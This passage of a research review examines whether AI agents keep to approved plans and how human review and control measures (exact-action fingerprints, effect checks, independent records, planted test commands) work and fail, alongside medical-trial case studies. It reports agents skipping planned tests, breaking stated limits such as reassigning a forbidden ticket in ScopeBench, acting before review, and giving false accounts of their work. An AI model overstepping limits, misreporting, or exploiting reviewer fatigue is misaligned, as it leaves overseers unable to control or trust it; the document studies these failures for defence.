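This is a geometric mean, so a very low value on one measure pulls the whole score down. In two of the paper's examples, the agent failed to fix the bug. In the first, it wrote its test before it looked for the faulty code, then changed the code and tested the change. All four phases occurred and the agent added no others, so c and f are 1. Three of the four were in the right relative order, so o is 0.75 and the score is 0.91. In the second, the agent found the code and changed it without testing, so c and o are both 0.5 and the score is 0.63.

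The score is a poor measure of danger. If an agent completed all four phases in order but also deleted a database, and the deletion counted as one extra phase, f would be 4/5 and the score would be 0.93. That is higher than the score of the agent that only wrote its test too early.

| Version of the plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Standard | Baseline for the other versions |
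| No plan | Fewer with all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| No test to reproduce the bug | Fewer with all four models |
| No test of the change | Far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | Little change, except a large drop with DeepSeek-R1 |
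| Code changed before the bug is reproduced | 196 instead of 191 with DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More with all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan, with a phase missing, is worse than no plan. How much worse is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 often broke down when the plan changed. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 of 497 tasks, a result that reflects the model's own weaknesses more than the effect of plans.

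Compliance varied widely between models. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the others. Even with these reminders, average compliance scores on unsolved tasks ranged from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.91 for Devstral-small.

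On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison uses only 31 tasks, which the researchers chose because at least one of the models could solve them.

Developers wrote this one plan for all bugs, and nobody approved it for a particular case. Skipping a phase of a general plan is less serious than skipping a safeguard that a reviewer asked for. The four models are also well behind the best now available.

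### Newer models and their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models that anyone can download. Each model wrote its own plan and then worked through the task with the plan in view. Software counted a plan as kept only if the agent carried out every step the software could check, in the planned order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

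| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text simulation | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Tasks on working copies of websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Software bugs | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

This standard is strict, since one missed step out of ten counts as failure. It is also hard to apply. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.35), and the software's judgments matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's.

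The most recent measurements come from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents planned and built whole computer games over several hours. AI reviewers sampled about 8% of the agents' actions and judged whether each followed the plan the agent had written before coding. On the largest games, all of GPT-6 Astra's sampled actions followed the plan. For Kimi K3, the share was 100% until the last quarter of the run, when it fell to 98.6%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it fell from 100% in the first half to 91.4% in the last quarter.

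Sampling an agent's actions can't reveal a step it left out. If a plan calls for a backup before a deletion and the agent skips the backup, every action it takes may still match the plan. The agents in the Waypoint experiment mostly broke commitments by omitting tests and final checks. Felder and colleagues ran those agents on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are also fairly recent models. The high figures for game building are therefore good evidence that new models seldom act outside their plans, but not that they complete every planned step.

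Bai and colleagues also found that agents broke rules about how to work, such as by starting to code when told only to plan. These breaches accounted for most of Kimi K3's lapses. They had little effect on the games, but an agent that starts work during planning acts before a reviewer can object.

Users also complain about divergence. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents' failures in Reddit posts. Departures from an agreed or expected course made up 11.5% of them, and false accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3%. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Failures to follow plans and instructions fell from 31% to 21% of the complaints between January 2025 and June 2026. Models may have improved, or users may have started complaining more about other failures.

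### Does the plan change what the agent does?

An agent's actions can match its plan without being guided by it, if the agent would have done the same things anyway. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows that removing the plan and seeing what changes can be a misleading test of whether the plan guided the agent.

They chose 160 tasks, mostly in customer service, in which the agent could usefully look up either of two things first. One plan put item A first, and a second plan, otherwise identical, put item B first. The agents also did each task with no plan. In the retail tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan changed the agent's choice by only 6 percentage points, which makes the plan look almost irrelevant. Switching to the other plan changed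 it by almost 91 points. The two results are related by simple arithmetic:

effect of switching = (A-first plan − no plan) + (no plan − B-first plan)

90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6

The first term is small because the agent already preferred A. In a further experiment, that preference depended largely on the order of the records. When Li and colleagues reversed the list, agents without a plan chose A less often by 63 to 98 points. With a plan, switching priorities moved the choice by 97 to 100 points in either order.

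Even a single sentence stating the priority changed how often agents made a given first choice by 87 to 100 percentage points in the retail and airline tasks. A reviewer's short edit can therefore redirect an agent, at least when both options are harmless, the choice comes early and the plan stays in view. The experiment did not test whether an agent still follows an edit hours later, or when it has a reason to do something else. Controlling the first step also did not clearly affect the outcome. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 percentage points lower to 8 points higher than without one, and most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

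A company that wants to know whether its agents follow approved plans should change a harmless step in a plan and see whether the agent follows the change. Comparing runs with and without the plan would miss the plan's influence wherever the plan matches what the agent would do anyway.

### Why agents depart from plans

Agents can depart from their plans because they learn new facts or because people change the task. *PIVOT* (2026) attributes divergence to incorrect assumptions and actions that turn out to be impossible, as when the agent tidying the shared drive finds a folder it cannot open. Nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's off-plan work on the largest games still served the goal, and typically it had been added and approved after the agent wrote its plan. The remedy in these cases is to revise the plan and decide again whether to approve it, because reminding the agent of the old plan would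 only hold it to something out of date.

As a run gets longer, the plan becomes a smaller part of what the model reads and may have less influence on it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed the same actions with and without the plan in the text and compared the model's internal activity before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In Qwen3, the difference grew during the run. The two versions of the text also differ in length and layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan's content.

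The results by plan length can help test this explanation. If an agent carries out each step with the same probability q, it keeps a whole plan of n steps with probability qⁿ. On the recorded web tasks, Qwen3.6 kept 31.5% of plans with 4–5 steps, 17.9% of those with 6–7 and 8.6% of those with 8–10. A constant q of 0.77 would give about 31%, 18% and 10%, so the decline can be explained without fading. The decline was steeper in the household simulation (36.5%, 9.5% and 1.2%), so something else made long plans harder to keep there, perhaps fading or harder tasks.

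Reminders are an easy remedy, but keeping the plan in the agent's context is not enough if the agent loses the rest of its history. When Mehta and Datta cut older messages to save space, the success rate fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. When they kept the plan and cut the rest, the success rate was 20.7%.

**Habits from training.** When Liu and colleagues told agents to change the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. When given no plan, it still followed most of the standard one. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined the instruction files that software projects write for coding agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. An organisation can test which of its instructions agents ignore, and should enforce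 those with software instead of repeating them.

A plan can leave out details that the agent must then decide for itself. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked how much of the information needed before coding appeared in agents' work. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and testing. An agent that fills such a gap badly hasn't departed from its plan. For example, the plan "delete duplicates" allows an agent to compare only file names, not contents, though a reviewer who had thought of this would have refused. Enforcing the plan more strictly won't help, because the fault is in the approved plan.

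### Useful and dangerous departures

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action and don't determine it. Her example is a canoeist who plans a route through a set of rapids. The plan helps the canoeist start in a good position, but once in the water, they have to respond to the current. On this view, some departure from the plan is a normal part of competent work. Doctors in clinical trials also depart from protocols, often in ways that endanger nobody.

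Some of the bug fixes are examples of useful departures. Without a plan, each of the four models fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, although only 4 to 16 of these differences per model persisted across repeated runs. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it. An agent that skipped the test produced a correct fix. It may have seen the answer in training, but a person in the same position might reasonably have skipped the test too.

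*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied departures that could do damage. It gave agents 30 security-testing tasks with limits stated in words, and each goal could be reached only by breaking a limit. In one task, an agent could read a restricted support ticket only by reassigning it to itself, which the instructions forbade. The right response was to stop and report that the goal was out of reach. Eight models stayed within the limits in 34% to 87% of runs. This is close to a worst case, because everyday tasks usually also have a permitted route. An AI judge that read the full record found 331 suspected violations that would have been missed by checking only whether the agent had delivered the forbidden result.

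The skipped test lowers a compliance score, but the reassigned ticket might not affect it. A reviewer should therefore write the limits separately from the steps. The agent can treat steps such as "find duplicates, then sort by department" as suggestions, but it must keep to limits such as "delete nothing and stay out of personal folders" whatever it discovers.

### Ways to make approval binding

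The strictest method ties approval to an exact action. *Faramesh* (2026) describes software that converts each proposed action into a standard form and computes a fingerprint from it. Two differently worded requests to deploy the same payments service get the same fingerprint. Any change in meaning produces a new fingerprint and requires a new decision. This stops an agent from getting one command approved and running another. But the same action can have different effects, as the build command does when it is harmless in one project and destructive in another. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 recorded changes to software, the approved file stayed the same while files it depended on changed.

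Requiring approval of each exact action makes an agent much less flexible. An agent tidying a shared drive would have to list every move before seeing the result of the first, and it would have to stop if a colleague renamed a file during the run. Exact approval suits a few irreversible actions, or a script that does the same thing every night.

Another method is to approve a result and cancel the approval if circumstances change. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present EffectMatch, a system they built to do this for databases and similar services. In their example, the approved result is that an invoice changes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes. The approval is valid for one use, one version of the plan and the current state of the data, so it lapses if the company blocks the supplier before the payment. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally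 and compares everything that changed with the approved result. If the database has also created an unapproved notification, EffectMatch undoes both changes and holds back any work that depends on them.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 business tasks, introducing faults such as missing or altered entries. It rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 correct runs without faults. Software that undid changes only when a tool reported an error accepted all 117 incorrect results, because the tools reported no errors. The researchers chose the faults and specified the expected results in advance. For many jobs, nobody can specify the result that precisely, and EffectMatch would then reject helpful extra changes along with harmful ones. It also can't undo a payment or message that has already reached another company.

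Requiring new approval for every departure from a plan's steps would cause many interruptions. In tests by Oota and colleagues, agents failed to keep to the full plan in 32% to 88% of runs, so at least that share of runs would have needed another decision. An organisation can reduce the interruptions, and the risk that reviewers approve requests without checking them, by requiring new approval only before the agent crosses a stated limit or takes an irreversible step.

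Software can also control the order of work by giving the agent one step of the plan at a time. Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans that the agent could revise after each step. In the household simulation, agents with fixed plans completed a share of tasks that was 4 to 11 percentage points lower. Across the whole study, though, fixed plans did better in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and task type. Software that enforces a plan will also carry out any dangerous steps in it, so neither design was a safety measure.

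Technical limits on what the agent can do are the most dependable way to enforce a prohibition, because they don't rely on the agent's cooperation. If the agent's account can move and rename files but not delete them, it cannot carry out step 4 of the tidying plan, even if it forgets or ignores the reviewer's objection. The limit has to cover every route to the same result, including a script the agent writes. EffectMatch does not start a protected operation if it finds a route it can neither observe nor block. However, such limits can also block useful actions, as when a ban on deletion stops the agent from removing true duplicates.

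The last method compares an independent record of the work with the plan. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can choose tools, write code and propose repairs, but can't edit the record, mark its own obligations as met or declare the job finished. Separate checks must supply evidence for each obligation before the job counts as finished. This addresses the skipped tests in the Waypoint experiment and the false reports that users complain about. The agent can still choose how to do the work, but if it has a good reason to skip a required step, it can't finish until someone waives that step. Each obligation also needs a check that software can run, and an instruction like "tidy the drive sensibly" has no such check. If an action can't be undone, the software has to make the comparison before the action takes effect.

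For the shared drive, an organisation could block deletion, restrict the agent to named folders, record every move so that someone can reverse it, and let the agent choose the order of its work. This would enforce the reviewer's limits with little loss of flexibility. But the payroll program would still fail if the agent followed the approved plan and moved the program's spreadsheet.

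## Reviewer workload and approval rates in everyday use

Holding an agent to its approved plan helps only if someone examined the plan before approving it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of plans, so plans seem to get closer attention than single actions. These rates don't measure how many dangers users catch. In a test with planted dangerous commands, people missed most of them, even early in a session.

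### Approval rates in deployed products

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, while an Anthropic post from August 2026 puts the figure at 97%. Neither post explains how the company calculated its figure, so the difference doesn't show that users became less careful.

These figures also leave out actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The share of sessions in which users let the agent run without asking rises with experience, from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*,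 which reports on an earlier Anthropic study.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but few of the listed reasons for interrupting concern danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

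Users reject many more plans than prompts. Anthropic says that users tend to care most about the overall strategy, which is what a plan describes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this: in about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A user may therefore reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

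Engineers at the software company Atlassian approved a larger share of plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, an agent built into the company's task tracker. HULA's plan lists the files it would change and describes the changes. The engineer can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA writes code only after the engineer approves. The engineer can then turn the code into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the project. The table tracks the tasks that engineers gave HULA over two months.

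| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| The code joined the project | 56 | 59% |

The 82% includes plans that engineers corrected before continuing, and the remaining 18% includes plans they simply abandoned, because the researchers counted anyone who did not continue as having dropped out.

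In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that HULA's planned changes matched the task, though few disagreed outright. Some engineers may have approved plans they doubted. Approval carried little risk, because the next step only produced code that they could inspect and discard, and they took only a quarter of that code any further. Approving a doubtful plan to see what it produces is reasonable when the result is a draft, but it would be dangerous if approval let an agent delete files. HULA also ran on GPT-4, so the quality of its plans is weak evidence about current agents.

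### Why a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. One reviewer refuses 95 of the dangerous actions and 205 harmless ones. Another refuses 300 at random, about 3 of which are dangerous. Both approve 97% of prompts. In general,

refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Knowing only the refusal rate leaves d almost completely open.

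Doctors face a similar stream of warnings when they prescribe drugs by computer. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 such alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would not have shown that prescribers handled the allergy alerts much better.

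Planting dangerous commands measures d directly. Anthropic's paid testers were less likely to refuse a planted command the longer their session had lasted. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline compares different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. It is still stronger evidence of habituation than any approval rate, because testers should have refused every planted command.

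Reading time can show that a reviewer did not read a plan. Most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a reviewer who approves a plan of that length after ten seconds cannot have read it all. A long delay doesn't show that the reviewer read the plan, because they may have been doing something else. Felder and colleagues' Waypoint system can log how long each section of a plan stays on the screen. Such a log would show if a reviewer never scrolled as far as a dangerous step, but not whether they understood a step they did see.

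Defects found later are the most relevant measure, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, and a model graded the harm.

The comparison also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. If, hypothetically, they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Without the actual flagging rates, the published percentages can't show which mode leads to less harm.

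### Reviewers who approved more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for up to six months. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025. The researchers compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
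|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, the reviewer commented without giving a verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%.

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes. Approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of people's reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

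The median time from opening a pull request to its review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had a growing backlog and spent less of that time reading, but they can't confirm this because the data show only when a review arrived.

Agents could create a backlog of reviews. Atlassian's 12,000 engineers submitted about 950,000 pull requests in 2024, or 79 each. If agents multiplied that by ten and each request took a colleague 20 minutes to review, every engineer would spend about 260 hours a year on reviews, or more than six working weeks. Reviewers with that workload might give each item only a minute or two, as some overworked ethics boards did in the 1990s.

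But better agents could produce the same results. Companies updated all four of the main agents in the study during 2025. If the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and find less to comment on.

Yu and colleagues compared these trends with reviews of human-written code in the same projects. Approval of that code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. However, the same pattern would also be expected if the agents improved and the human programmers did not.

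Another finding is meant to separate habituation from improvement. In a statistical model, approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. However, each person gains experience as time passes, so their effects are hard to separate. Experience could also lead to better code, because people may learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them.

Yu and colleagues also found that reviewers who became more approving tended to comment less. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection because people mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so a careful reader of faultless code might write nothing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so habituation remains plausible but unproven.

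*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, the September 2026 follow-up, weakens part of the case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalysed the same reviews, so their finding that approval rose is not an independent replication. They expected tired reviewers to write vaguer, more repetitive comments. They measured vocabulary variety, word predictability, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether comments asked for action. None of these measures declined steadily, and the average comment was about as long at the end as at the beginning.

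Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but their comments were no less specific. The follow-up also found no clear trend in approval of human-written code, whereas the first paper had reported a fall.

Careless wording also did not give early warning of careless approval. If anything, approval changed before technical detail did. Software that compared the meaning of a reviewer's comments could tell whether they came from the early or late half of that person's comments 66% of the time, while always guessing "late" would have been right 55% of the time. The improvement is too small to justify confronting a particular reviewer.

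Both papers concern finished code. Reviewers can run code and read the test results, but a plan only tells them what the agent intends to do. They might therefore grow careless sooner with plans than with code. Or they might stay more careful, because a plan is shorter and they care more about its contents. Nobody seems to have followed reviewers of plans over time.

### How developers describe their own plan reviews

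Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, seven of whom described habits that an approval rate would not reveal. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

One reviewer spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read the plan carefully but barely reviewed the finished code, because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Each habit makes sense if the other check is sound. But skimming the plan lets the agent do something irreversible before anyone looks closely, and skimming the code relies on the agent to follow the plan, which agents often fail to do. If one colleague approves the plan expecting someone to read the code, and another approves the code because someone has already read the plan, nobody checks the work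 properly.

Reviewers who skip part of a plan can lose time even when nothing dangerous happens. One developer said reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another had answered so many requests for confirmation that approving became a reflex: "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

In a larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found similar reasons for uneven attention. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may only be tired. Such software would treat the "Enter, Enter, Enter" developer's approvals as a preference for less oversight.

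### Would fewer prompts help?

Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The obvious remedy is to ask people less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding actions, most of them hard to judge. Software gave each action a risk score, ran the low-scoring ones and sent the rest to an imaginary reviewer, whose chance of catching a danger was

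r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every danger up to action C, then gets steadily worse. If C is 25, the reviewer catches one danger in five from the 65th action onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangers that got through at that setting | Dangers that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
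|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation shows that more review can be less safe if people tire in this way. It can't show that they do, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands when they were fresh. Reviewers who performed like those testers would still miss about 83% of such commands, even if an organisation cut the number of prompts so far that they never tired. Fatigue explains, at most, the further fall to about 5% in long sessions, so most of the misses have some other cause.

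One cause may be that the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command that runs a script, for example, may look routine whatever the script contains. Reducing the number of prompts might persuade some users not to turn on automatic approval, but it wouldn't make the remaining prompts clearer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved far fewer unsafe actions when the screen explained the consequences.

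Plan review can reduce prompts, since one decision replaces dozens. The benefit disappears if the user postpones the hard questions. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules to "ask" went on to approve two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

### Matching the review to the risk

Developers interviewed by Felder and colleagues often gave small changes straight to an agent, but spent more time planning work on large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components.

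Usage data suggest that review isn't always scaled to risk. The Decoder reports that 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws. Complex tasks aren't necessarily riskier, and long tasks are harder to supervise, but an organisation that scaled review to risk would probably want more oversight of the complex ones.

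Hospitals have tested the idea with drug alerts. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about dangerous drug combinations. One sorted its alerts by severity. The most severe blocked the prescription until the doctor changed it, and the mildest appeared without interrupting the doctor's work. The other hospital interrupted doctors with every alert in the same way.

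Doctors complied with all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital, mostly because the block left them no choice, and with 34% at the second. Moderately severe alerts are better evidence about attention, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors complied with 29% of these at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and even 29% is low. But the results suggest that removing trivial warnings makes people take the others more seriously, and that a block works better than a warning when the danger is clear.

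Reviewers may disagree about which plans are risky. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge the same 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did. An organisation can avoid some of this disagreement by basing the decision on facts that are easier to establish, such as whether a step deletes something, spends money or sends data outside the company.

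Anthropic recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems (the systems that customers rely on). That advice makes sense only if those users review much more carefully than the company's testers did. They probably would, since their own systems are at stake, but Anthropic did not test this in its study.

### Rotating reviewers and planting test cases

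Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too much of the agents' code. Mitchell and colleagues also propose moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. Neither paper tested whether rotation helps reviewers catch more dangers.

Anthropic's testers got worse at reviewing within a single session, so a break after 30 prompts might help more than a change of staff every quarter, although nobody has measured whether attention recovers after a break. A new reviewer might help if attention fades over months. But rotation can also remove a reviewer who knows that the payroll program reads a certain spreadsheet, and a newcomer reviewing the tidying plan would not know to look for it.

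Yu and colleagues also recommend a second look when one reviewer approves many items in a row. This would work better for plans than for permission prompts. If decisions were independent and a reviewer approved 97% of prompts, the chance of 50 approvals in a row would be 22% (0.97⁵⁰), so such a run would mean little. At Claude Code's approval rate for plans, about 61%, the chance of even ten in a row would be 0.7%. A reviewer with such a run may simply have received good plans, but someone should check the approvals.

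Planted test cases have better support, though the evidence comes from visual search rather than plan review. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People seem to search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything, so planted cases could keep reviewers alert as well as measure what they miss.

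If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, planting 20 more raises the share of dangerous plans from 0.1% to about 2% and adds 2% to the reading time. That share is still far below the 50% at which Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers did well, so the gain in alertness might be small. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted plans, especially if the same few dangers keep appearing. A company could make them harder to recognise by altering one step in a real plan and restoring the original after the review. Anthropic's test similarly changed only the text of the prompt, so a tester who approved the dangerous command did no damage.

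## Case reports from medical research and from AI agents

Planted test cases show how often reviewers miss a danger. Investigations of real disasters can show how a missed danger led to harm, and whether anyone could still have stopped it. Three questions apply to each case: was the danger visible in the approved plan, did the work depart from the plan, and which check could have stopped the harm? In two of the four medical cases below, better review of the protocol would probably have prevented most of the harm. In the other two, the clearest failures came after approval. In the four cases after those, AI agents mostly broke limits that someone had already set. Probably nobody had approved a written plan in any of these four.

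### Hexamethonium at Johns Hopkins, 2001

Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in June 2001 after inhaling a chemical called hexamethonium in a study of how deep breaths relax the airways. The US Office for Human Research Protections (2001) visited the university the next month and found failures in both the review and the conduct of the study.

Published evidence already linked hexamethonium to lung damage. Neither the researchers nor the ethics board obtained it, though the office said they could have found it through routine database searches or in recent textbooks. The board also had no animal data on inhaling the chemical and did not ask for any. It didn't know that the researchers were using a laboratory product whose label ruled out use as a drug.

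A reader could not see the danger from the protocol alone, but could have found it within hours by searching for the chemical by name. The rules required the full board to discuss the study at a meeting, but it never did. The board skipped this step for most new studies, and the office suspected that the medical school's boards had too much research to oversee.

According to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes*, the lead researcher relied mainly on a 1978 study to show that people could safely inhale large doses. Two volunteers in that study had fallen ill, one of them seriously, but its researchers had not reported this, which made the later protocol look safer than it was.

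The researchers also departed from the protocol. Without the board's approval, they changed the liquid used to dissolve the chemical and the device that delivered it, and they skipped a required test of each solution. The office did not say that these changes caused the death. A more serious lapse was giving hexamethonium to others before the first volunteer's symptoms had cleared and before telling the board about them. That volunteer had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. Roche was the third person to receive the chemical.

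A proper search before approval could therefore have saved her, and so could a pause when the first volunteer fell ill. The researchers had also skipped another advance check, which was getting the drug regulator's permission. They and the board believed that the study didn't need it because it wasn't testing a treatment, according to *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001).

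### TGN1412 in London, 2006

In March 2006, six healthy men became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate part of the immune system. The drug caused a cytokine storm, an excessive release of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, and by midnight that day all six needed intensive care.

The company running the trial had considered this possibility. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics board, on the drug company's notepaper, that called the risk low but not completely excluded. The board had requested an immunologist's opinion and a simpler information sheet, and had asked about payments to volunteers and screening for tuberculosis and HIV. Neither the board nor the regulator's medical assessor asked how staff would treat a cytokine storm, or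 why they planned to dose eight men within two hours.

Staff dosed eight men at ten-minute intervals starting at 8:00, giving six the drug and two a placebo. The last of the six received the drug at 9:00. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after dosing, so the first man would have begun to feel ill at about that time or later. If staff had waited several hours after the first dose, they would probably have seen the reaction in one man and spared the other five.

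The danger to the first man was much harder to see than the short gaps between doses, which reviewers could spot without understanding the biology. Monkeys had tolerated far larger doses, perhaps because they lacked the immune cells that caused the reaction in people. *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?* calls the mismatch a "black swan", because nothing in the animal results would have prompted a reviewer to ask about it.

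They may have missed the gaps because they assumed that staff would dose one person at a time. According to Relias Media's *UK clinical trial disaster highlights how much the industry still doesn't know*, Greg Koski, a former head of the US research protection office, suspected that most ethics boards assume this, though the regulations did not require it. Hedgecoe (2013), in *A deviation from standard design?*, argues instead that a risky way of dosing had come to seem normal to the regulators, the company and the board. If so, a reviewer could have read the schedule carefully and still approved it.

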